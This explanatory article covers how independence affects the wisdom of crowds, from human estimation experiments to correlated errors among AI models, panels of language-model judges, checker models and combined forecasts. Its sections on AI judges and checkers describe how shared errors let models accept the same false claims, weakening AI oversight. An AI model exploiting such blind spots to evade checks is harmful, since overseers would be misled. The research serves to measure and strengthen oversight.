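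The queue does badly because a choice hides most of the evidence behind it. Suppose people instead announced their estimate of the chance that A was better. The third person, whose tip favoured B, would say 70 per cent rather than the 84 per cent that two tips for A would justify, and everyone after her could work out what her tip was. For the same reason, a cascade can break easily. If two people published their tips for B, the odds would return to even.

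### Seeing other people's numbers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment that tested a mild form of contact among 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, the students estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. They estimated each quantity five times and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, they saw the group's mean for two of the questions, everyone's estimates for two others, and no information about the others' answers for the remaining two.

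Most guesses were too low and a few were enormous. There were 198 murders, but the mean of the first guesses was 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so reduces the effect of a few huge ones. For the murders, the geometric mean was 174.

When students saw other people's estimates, their guesses became much less spread out, but the crowd's error hardly changed. The truth also lay closer to the edge of the range of guesses. The side of the truth with fewer guesses had about one fewer of the 12 than when students couldn't see other people's estimates. Students nevertheless became more confident.

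Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing each other's answers made people's estimates more alike without changing the crowd's error, and concluded that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds. But the crowd's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their answers, so if the variance fell and the crowd's error stayed the same, the members must have become more accurate on average. A later reanalysis of the data confirmed this. Social influence mainly harms an outsider who asks the group for advice and mistakes its agreement for accuracy.

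Larger groups gave a more favourable result. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked people online to estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar, and linked them in networks of 40. Each person answered alone, saw the mean answer of the people they were linked to, and revised twice. In some networks everyone had four links. In others, shaped like a star, one randomly chosen person was linked to all the rest, who saw only that person's answer. A control group revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

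The table gives the distance of the crowd's mean from the truth, in standard deviations of the first guesses.

| Network | Before contact | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Four links each | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, central guess pulls the mean towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, central guess pulls the mean away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |

In the equal networks, the mean improved in 12 of 13 trials, even though the spread fell by 43 per cent. The star networks showed no reliable gain overall, because the result depended on whether the central person happened to pull the others in the right direction, as in a crowd that copies an opinion leader. Putting a proven judge in the centre would not have helped much, since people who were accurate on one type of question were hardly more accurate on another (the correlation was about 0.04 or less).

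The equal networks improved because accurate people changed their answers less. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 105 and 145, so their mean is 125. If both move halfway towards the other's guess, the mean stays at 125. If the first moves only a fifth of the way and the second moves halfway, they end at 113 and 125, and the mean falls to 119. The mean improved most in the groups where accurate people were most resistant to changing their answers. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that influence tends to help if accurate people are more central and harder to sway.

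In a doctoral thesis, Becker (2018) argues that Lorenz and colleagues' experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size. The crowd's error fell by only about a tenth, while the average individual's fell by 23 per cent, so seeing others' answers helped individuals more than the crowd.

### Talking in small groups

People who talk can exchange reasons as well as numbers. In Gürçay, Mellers and Baron's *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2014), students answered 16 questions privately, discussed each one for 90 seconds in online groups of eight to ten, and then answered privately again. Their second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who answered twice without a discussion did not improve on any. However, these results are for individual accuracy, which can improve even when the accuracy of the crowd's average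 does not.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested the crowd's average on an audience of 5,180 at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. People had 20 seconds to answer each of eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone. The comparison includes only the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete answer sheets.

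The average of just four group answers had an error 49 per cent smaller than the average of all 1,400 first guesses. Averaging that many separate guesses cancels almost all the noise, so nearly all the remaining error is shared bias, and the groups could halve the error only by reducing that bias. On questions nobody had discussed, averages of second answers were less than 3 per cent more accurate than averages of first answers, so a second chance to think does not explain the gain.

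However, one group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first guesses, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than the average of their ten members' first guesses. Discussion brought each group's members closer together but pushed the groups further apart. In effect, it replaced some of the bias that everyone shared with noise that differed between groups, and averaging several groups removed much of that noise. For the same reason, averaging the second answers of five people from different groups beat averaging every first guess in the auditorium, and averaging people from different groups gave 26 per cent less error than averaging people from the same group.

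The groups did more than average their members' guesses. Navajas and colleagues simulated seven rules that a group might have followed, including taking the median and following the most confident member, and the groups' real answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the rules. One rule gave more weight to people who had changed their minds least, and *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explores a related idea. In a repeat of the experiment with 100 students, participants rated sharing arguments as the most important way they had reached agreement. The average of four of these groups' answers was also more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first guesses from the auditorium.

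The evidence is still narrow because, as the psychologist Tania Lombrozo points out in WPSU's *No Man Is An Island* (2018), it comes from two studies of general-knowledge questions. Someone who remembers that the Eiffel Tower is about as tall as a hundred-storey building can quickly correct the others, but experts arguing about next year's inflation may have no such fact to share.

### Why the experiments disagree

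Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and 54 estimation tasks. They argue that when people interact, some always have more influence than others, and that whether this helps depends on how their first guesses are distributed. If the guesses are spread evenly around the truth, unequal influence makes the group less accurate. If most are moderate and a few are enormous, it often helps, because the influential person is probably one of the moderate majority.

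Suppose the truth is 200 and five people guess 100, 150, 200, 250 and 5,000. Their mean is 1,140. They then see each other's answers and revise their own. Suppose the new mean gives one person, chosen at random, a third of the weight and the original mean the rest. It is then between 793 and 843 in four cases out of five, and 2,427 when the person chosen is the one who guessed 5,000. Contact usually brings the group closer to the truth, and Almaatouq and colleagues measure success by how often this happens. But the one large failure raises the average squared error by 47 per cent. The median of the original guesses is exactly 200, without any contact.

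Part of the disagreement probably arises because Lorenz and colleagues measured the crowd by its geometric mean, which already limited the effect of the most extreme guesses, so seeing other people's answers had less left to correct. Their students also exchanged only numbers, while the audience in Buenos Aires could explain why a number was absurd. But in ordinary discussion, talkative people gain influence whether or not they are right. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) examines how communication within a group affects the accuracy of its combined estimate.

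### One person guessing twice

A person who guesses twice is the extreme case of judges who know each other's answers. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler proposed in 2008 that averaging the two guesses would still improve accuracy, because part of a person's error varies from one guess to the next.

van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, tested this with 1.2 million guesses from a Dutch casino chain. Visitors competed for €100,000 by estimating how many objects were in a giant champagne glass, and about 60,000 people a year guessed more than once. Averaging a person's first two guesses did beat either guess alone. But after allowing for learning, even an unlimited number of guesses from one person was worth only about 1.5 guesses from different people.

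The gain is small because each person has a lasting tendency to guess too high or too low, and repeating the guess does not remove it. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that the variance of these tendencies is about twice that of the noise between one person's guesses. Leaving aside the bias that everyone shares, the errors in one person's guesses therefore have a correlation of about two thirds, so the formula for the effective number of judges gives the same limit of 1.5.

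Waiting between guesses helps, because people partly forget how they arrived at the first one. Averaging two guesses made at the same moment reduced squared error by 16 to 18 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for guesses more than five weeks apart. The players chose when to guess, so other differences between them may have contributed. A preregistered replication of Vul and Pashler's experiment also found no benefit from delay.

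The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports a survey in which about 6,900 readers estimated a distance of 2,486 km twice. The typical first guess was off by 918 km. Averaging it with the same person's second guess reduced the error to 916 km at best, while averaging two people's first guesses reduced it to 714 km.

Herzog and Hertwig tried to make the second guess less like the first. They asked half of their 101 students to assume that their first date for a historical event was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a new estimate. Ideally, the two guesses should fall on either side of the truth (Herzog and Hertwig, 2013). Jarrett (2009) reports in *Unleash the crowd within* that averaging the two guesses improved accuracy by 4.1 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for students who simply guessed again.

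*Quantifying Accuracy Improvement* disputes that the instructions caused this. Students who just guessed again often repeated their first answer, and averaging two identical answers changes nothing. The difference between the two groups disappears when accuracy is measured in ways that aren't affected by how often people repeat themselves. An opposed second guess is therefore worth trying when nobody else is available, but asking one other person is a much safer way to improve an estimate.

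### What to do when collecting judgements

People should write down their answers before they hear anyone else's. This takes almost no effort and preserves their independent judgements, which can't be recovered after a discussion. It also prevents cascades if whoever combines the answers uses the ones written down beforehand. Asking for a probability or a number, with the main reason for it, reveals more evidence than asking for a choice.

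Discussion is most useful when people hold different facts or can spot each other's mistakes. Twenty people will probably do better if they split into four separate groups of five and average the groups' answers than if they all talk in one group. If the members must all hear from one another, the Delphi method avoids some of the problems of a meeting. A moderator collects private estimates and reasons, circulates them without names, and lets people revise over several rounds. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1999 review in which Delphi groups usually did better than ordinary discussion groups.

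Separating people does not keep their judgements independent if they all consult the same AI model first. An organiser can ask them to answer both before and after consulting it, then compare the two sets of answers to see how far the group has converged. Anyone using the final estimate should see the spread of the first set, because the narrower spread of the second may only reflect that people copied the model.

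## How correlated are the errors of different AI models?

Two AI models can agree on most questions even if their errors are independent. If two such models are each right 90 per cent of the time, both are right on 81 per cent of questions, so they agree on at least that many. If each is right half the time, both are right on only 25 per cent. Raw agreement therefore tends to rise as models improve, whether or not they make the same mistakes.

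Researchers use several measures that distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct answers. Suppose two language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, answer 100 four-option questions, and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 70 and both are wrong on 10, and on six of those 10 they choose the same wrong option.

| Measure | This pair | Two independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 76% | 65% |
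| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.375 | 0 |
| Chance-adjusted agreement | 0.31 | 0 |

The error correlation is the correlation between two models' scores when a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer scores 0. The two models are wrong together on 10 per cent of questions, whereas independent models with the same error rates would be wrong together on 4 per cent. Dividing the difference, 0.06, by the variance of each model's errors, 0.16, gives a correlation of 0.375.

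The last measure comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, who call it CAPA:

chance-adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for shared right answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 for shared wrong ones, or 0.653. Error consistency, an older measure, counts two wrong models as agreeing even if their answers differ, but CAPA does not. CAPA can also use the probability that each model gives to every option, which helps when two models split their probability 49 to 51 and 51 to 49, because they are almost identical although their top answers differ.

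Error correlation measures whether two models tend to be wrong on the same questions, but not whether they choose the same wrong option. That matters for a vote, because the right answer can still win if the wrong answers are spread across several options. The rate of matching wrong answers does measure this, but not how often both models are wrong.

### Shared errors in hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared error in three datasets. Two are multiple-choice leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The résumé ratings have no right or wrong options, so Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences (residuals).

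| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Questions or ratings per model | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
| Measure of shared error | Same wrong answer | Same wrong answer | Correlation of residuals |
| Average over all pairs | 0.42 | 0.60 | Not given |
| Expected by chance | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Typical pair from different companies | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Added if both come from one company | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
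| Added if both share an architecture | 0.08 | Not tested | Not tested |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance on the questions that both models got wrong. The chance level is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

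A shared company or architecture raised the correlation only modestly, and on the résumés the company effect was not statistically significant. Accuracy mattered more on HELM. The regression there predicts that two models from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 74 per cent of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52 per cent if both are one standard deviation less accurate.

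Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups.

Some of this correlation may come from the tests rather than from how developers build models. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and good models may prefer them. Faulty answer keys would have a similar effect, because accurate models would give the same right answer and all be marked wrong. The résumé figure is probably too high because both residuals subtract the same human rating, so any error in that rating appears in both.

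Small models asked for rough numerical estimates also share most of their error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 of them and found that two models' errors had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67, after limiting the influence of extreme items. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the shared error by only about 5 per cent. By the formula for the effective number of judges, a correlation of 0.65 makes any number of such models equivalent to at most about 1.5 independent ones. The people who dated historical events without instructions in Keck and Tang's experiment had an error correlation of 0.16, though on a different task.

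### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use one language model to mark another's answers. If the judge marks by comparing them with its own answers, it accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects right answers that don't. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

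Goel and colleagues had nine AI models mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After controlling for the marked models' accuracy, the correlation between marks and similarity of mistakes was between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version the small Qwen scored 41 per cent and the Llama 51 per cent.

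A panel of different judges should reduce such quirks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 questions about short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. Kohli then simulated how accurate the nine models' majority vote would have been if each model had kept its own error rates on easier and harder questions but erred independently.

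| Task | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Panel if independent | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (first set) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| The same question (second set) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| Which of two hypotheses explains the facts? | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |

On the first set, the average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 effective judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. They gave a unanimous answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9 per cent) were wrong, so unanimity was not near-proof of a correct answer.

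Using judges from different companies did little to help. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.9, because the best judges failed on the same items. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent. Weighting the judges by past accuracy, or using a statistical method that infers each judge's reliability, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to an independent panel.

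Kohli's comparison with the best judge puts the panel at a disadvantage, because nobody knows which judge is best until someone has checked the answers. The nine judges averaged 67.5 per cent on the first set, so the panel beat a typical member by 4.5 points. Kohli also estimates that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 effective judges, but this comparison favours people because the majority of the same crowd defined the right answers, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct.

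Enlarging the panel did not help either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, put 32 judges on the same three tasks and got 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. On a fourth task, judging whether online comments were toxic, a different panel of 32 got 1.7. The count changes if the goal is to reproduce how people split on an item instead of picking the majority label. By that measure, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people on the first three tasks.

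Li and colleagues improved panels of the five or seven most accurate judges by replacing one or two members with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points because the replaced judges had largely duplicated the others. They chose the panels by their scores on the same questions, so the gain on new questions is probably smaller.

There is little evidence on the newest models. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), OpenAI models judged where an AI agent's attempt at a task had gone wrong. Two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with the older GPT-5.5 or o3, so the paper treats the four as two lineages with different biases. But these agreement rates count shared correct answers as well as shared errors, and two more accurate models would also agree more often because both would be right more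 often. The older models also changed their own answers from one pass to the next, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

### When every model is wrong

A vote can only choose among the answers it receives, so it fails whenever every model is wrong. A router, which sends each question to the model it expects to do best, fails in the same case. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often every model is wrong in a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Some tests used only part of the pool.

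| Test | Models | Questions | Best model | At least one model right | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 questions |
| Programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 questions |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | None |

A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of AI models predicts that all 67 would fail together on about 2.2 per cent of the mathematics problems. They did so on 5.2 per cent. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but the gap between the predicted and actual rates grew steadily as Chen added models to the pool.

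Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models in a group are wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If all three are independent, they are all wrong on an eighth of questions. But they could instead all be wrong on a quarter of questions, with a different model being the only one wrong on each of the other three quarters. They could also never all be wrong together, if all three are right on a quarter of questions and a different pair is wrong on each of the other three quarters. Each model's error rate and the pairwise correlations are the same in all three cases.

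Question format also matters. When Chen put 79 of the science questions to the models without the answer options, there were ten that no model got right. With the options, at least one model got each question right. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so among dozens of models at least one is almost always right by luck. The 100 per cent in the table is therefore a generous limit.

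Chen trained or prompted four routers on a pool of 15 models. The best router captured 9 per cent of the possible gain over the best single model, and the others matched that model or did worse. Across all 455 groups of three from the pool, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best model on the harder questions and 2 points less accurate on the easier ones. But when the models were similarly accurate, three different models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average, because the different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated answers.

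*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of the 15 models tested was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

### Shared errors or hard questions?

Kim and colleagues' chance level assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting, and the error correlation does not adjust for question difficulty. If two models err independently on each problem in Dietrich and Spiekermann's mix of easy and hard problems, their errors still have a correlation of 0.32 over the whole set, because both models do worse on the hard half.

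Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with a baseline that allows for difficulty. (Nikhil Garg is also an author of the study by Kim and colleagues.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing:

chance of a right answer = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Excess correlation is what remains after accounting for this prediction. Including difficulty sharply reduced most of the excess, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

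This does not settle the matter, because nobody knows the difficulty of a question in advance. The method infers it from the models' answers, so a mistake that all the models share makes the question look hard. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess correlation among OpenAI's models when they analysed those models alone, but it appeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

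Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists among the Hugging Face models, since these form clusters that match their origins better than their strengths in particular subjects. They leave the question open for HELM, whose models differ mainly in overall ability. They advise researchers to decide beforehand which causes of agreement count as expected, and to check whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines. Goel and colleagues also examined difficulty and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so the two analyses support different conclusions.

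The baseline matters a lot for deciding whether AI developers have made their models too alike. It matters much less for predicting how a crowd of models will do, because a majority vote fails when most of the models are wrong, whatever the reason. The reason matters again when choosing new models for the crowd, since a different kind of model can help only if the question is easier for it.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer evidence that choosing models that write differently can reduce a group's errors. They compared 38 models from 20 providers. For each pair, they used the mistakes of the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They also measured how differently the two models write by testing how much better their replies to 100 everyday prompts compress together than apart,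 after allowing for length and the characters used. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, although the correlation was modest (−0.22). Five-model groups chosen for this difference gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of equally accurate models.

### Accuracy or independence in a second checker

When one model checks another, the dangerous case is a false claim that both accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate of such cases into two parts. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and those errors have correlation ρ, then:

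false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The share of false claims that two models both accept is the overlap that independent errors would produce plus the extra overlap from correlation. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both accept 4 + 5.8 = 9.8 per cent. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and cutting both error rates to 17 per cent reduces it to 8.0 per cent.

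Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, on five datasets. They took each model's verdict both from its output and from probes, simple classifiers trained on its internal activity. The probes reduced false agreement from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent, almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The accuracy of a second model used as a checker therefore matters, as well as who made it.

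Researchers can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, so the percentage of claim pairs on which this happens is a minimum for their rate of false agreement. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

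## Do combined model forecasts beat the best single model?

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 12 language models for the probability of each of 31 events in a live forecasting tournament and took the median of the answers. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 human forecasters, though 31 questions can reveal only large differences. As Douven points out in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the study used only the median and did not test whether a better way of combining the forecasts would beat the best of the 12 models.

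Single models have improved a great deal since then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's latest comparison on questions about future events, models likely matched the best human forecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). If one model can do that well, a combination has to beat it to be worth the extra cost.

### Which models to combine

Aitchison and colleagues asked how best to divide five forecasts per question among five AI models: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting. They scored all 101 possible divisions with at most three forecasts from any one model, using 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website. On their scale, always saying 50 per cent earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100.

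The best team took two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but the best team without it scored 1.7 points lower. Leaving out the specially trained model lowered the score by 0.6 points, and leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, so one could replace another. Grok 4 and the specially trained model were about as accurate but gave different probabilities. However, Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team and scored it on the same 113 questions, without confidence intervals, so some of these differences may be due to luck.

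In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, of whether two models together can beat a third that is better than either. They used forecasts that 70 models made on ForecastBench between July 2024 and June 2026. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that every member had answered. In each group they set aside the most accurate model and combined every pair of the others, which gave 1,121 pairs.

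In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of models matched or beat the strongest model on half of the questions, using weights learned on the other half. But only 28 per cent of all pairs did so, and only 6 per cent did when their forecasts were simply averaged. A group has about 70 pairs on average, so one may come out ahead by luck, and nobody could have identified it in advance. However, Peng and colleagues picked the strongest model in hindsight, which makes it harder to beat. Larger combinations did little better, succeeding in 12 groups with three models and 11 with four or five.

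Combining two models with learned weights beat both members in 96 per cent of pairs, compared with 66 per cent for the simple mean. The learned weights worked especially well on financial questions, where the strongest models had Brier scores between 0.210 and 0.247, hardly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 per cent.

### Answers in the training data

Researchers often test forecasting models on events that have already happened, because they can score the answers immediately. But a language model is trained on text written up to a certain date, its training cutoff, and that text may include the outcome, so the model can answer correctly from memory. This problem, called contamination, makes newer models look like better forecasters than they are.

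Douven measured the effect with 15 models and 254 questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction market. Five were small models run on a local computer (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Phi-4 14B and Qwen 2.5 7B), and ten ran in the cloud (three versions each of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, plus DeepSeek). None could search the internet. The table gives the Brier score of each group's mean forecast, first on Douven's initial set of 208 questions and then on 94 that closed after every model's cutoff.

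| Crowd | Initial 208 questions | 94 questions after every cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cloud models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Five small models | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| Small models' error, relative to the cloud models' | 35.8% higher | 8.9% higher |

The gap shrank because the cloud models got worse, while the small models, most of which had early cutoffs, stayed about the same. This is what one would expect if the cloud models had remembered some of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70 per cent of the questions that closed before its cutoff and 44 per cent of those that closed afterwards. In the rankings of single models, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth. With only 94 questions, some of this movement is probably due to chance.

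Douven then compared ways of combining all 15 models on the 94 uncontaminated questions. The median had a Brier score of 0.343 and the mean 0.313. Logistic regression, a simple method that learns a weight for each model, scored 0.241 after training on 160 older questions. A small neural network trained on the same older questions scored 0.264. Both trained methods beat every single model, but only logistic regression beat the score of 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50 per cent.

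Douven attributes the gain to models whose errors differ. The size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with how independent its errors were, and hardly at all with its accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so the method used those models' forecasts as evidence in the opposite direction.

Caution could explain part of the gain. A formula that used only two models, Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.243, nearly as well as the logistic regression:

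forecast = 1 / (1 + e^−(Gemini Pro's probability − Claude Haiku's probability))

The difference between two probabilities is always between −1 and 1, so this formula always gives a forecast between 27 and 73 per cent, which avoids the heavy penalties for being confidently wrong. The logistic regression was closer to the truth than the plain mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, and its advantage came from a few questions on which it did much better. Comparing it with a plain mean pulled towards 50 per cent would show how much of the gain depends on having several different models.

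### Combinations that tie or lose

In newer tests, combined forecasts often do no better than the best single model. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the best of four models had a Brier score of 0.217 in the last round of forecasts, while the mean of all four scored 0.219 and the median 0.215. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 104 World Cup matches. The average of their forecasts improved on the typical model by only 0.0047 and did not differ significantly from any of the seven. The models' forecasts were so similar that averaging them cancelled out little error.

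Combined forecasts lost most clearly to the best single model in a tournament on business ventures. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested twenty models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek 3.2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, using 30 technology projects from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects had all launched after the models' training cutoffs and were still raising money, so their final totals could not have been in the training data. The models compared the projects two at a time and predicted which would raise more. Csaszar and colleagues turned these choices into a ranking and measured its correlation with the money raised.

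| Judge or combination | Correlation with the actual ranking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |
| The best three models | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best of three human investors | 0.67 |
| The best of three human investors | 0.45 |
| Crowd of 346 managers | 0.19 |

Only one of the combinations tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini, beat the best single model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Combining all 20 models did worse than using Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

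But nobody knew beforehand that Gemini 2.5 Pro would win. On a second set of 26 projects, it scored about 0.63 and a version of GPT-5 scored about 0.69. The models' rankings in the two tournaments had a correlation of 0.54, so past results were a useful but imperfect guide. So these combinations, like Kohli's panels of AI judges, were compared with a competitor chosen in hindsight.

Combined epidemic forecasts also have trouble beating the best single model. Between April 2020 and November 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined forecasts from 28 models of Covid-19, none of them language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) gives each error relative to that of a naive forecast that repeats the latest figure. The combination had a relative error of 0.66, against 0.67 for the best single model and 0.87 for the median model, which made it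 1 per cent better than the best model and 24 per cent better than a typical one. For influenza, the agency's combined forecast ranked second in 2021 and fifth of 17 in 2022.

### Skill gaps and correlated errors

As with human judges, combining model forecasts beats the best single model when the models are about equally good and their errors are not too strongly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models, now several generations old, for forecasts on 568 Metaculus questions that had already closed. Claude Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.161, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.182 and GPT-4o 0.183. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Part of this correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted, as with hard test questions, but it still makes the three models worth only about 1.2 independent forecasters.

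Even so, these figures imply that the mean of the three models would score about 0.150, about 7 per cent better than Claude Sonnet alone. The mean does better because the other two models are close to Claude Sonnet in skill, with typical errors only 6 or 7 per cent larger. Under the condition for beating the best judge, the mean would do worse than Claude Sonnet if the other two models' errors were more than about 13 per cent larger.

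The same arithmetic accounts for the Covid-19 result. Dudley and Eisenberg estimate that the models' errors have an average correlation of about 0.60, which makes 28 equally good models as useful as 1.6 independent ones. The typical error shrinks with the square root of that number, so a typical relative error of 0.87 should fall to about 0.68. The actual figure was 0.66, but the match is rough because the correlation comes from a different selection of models and a longer period. Dudley and Eisenberg recommend rewarding teams whose models add something new to the combination, even if they are less accurate alone.

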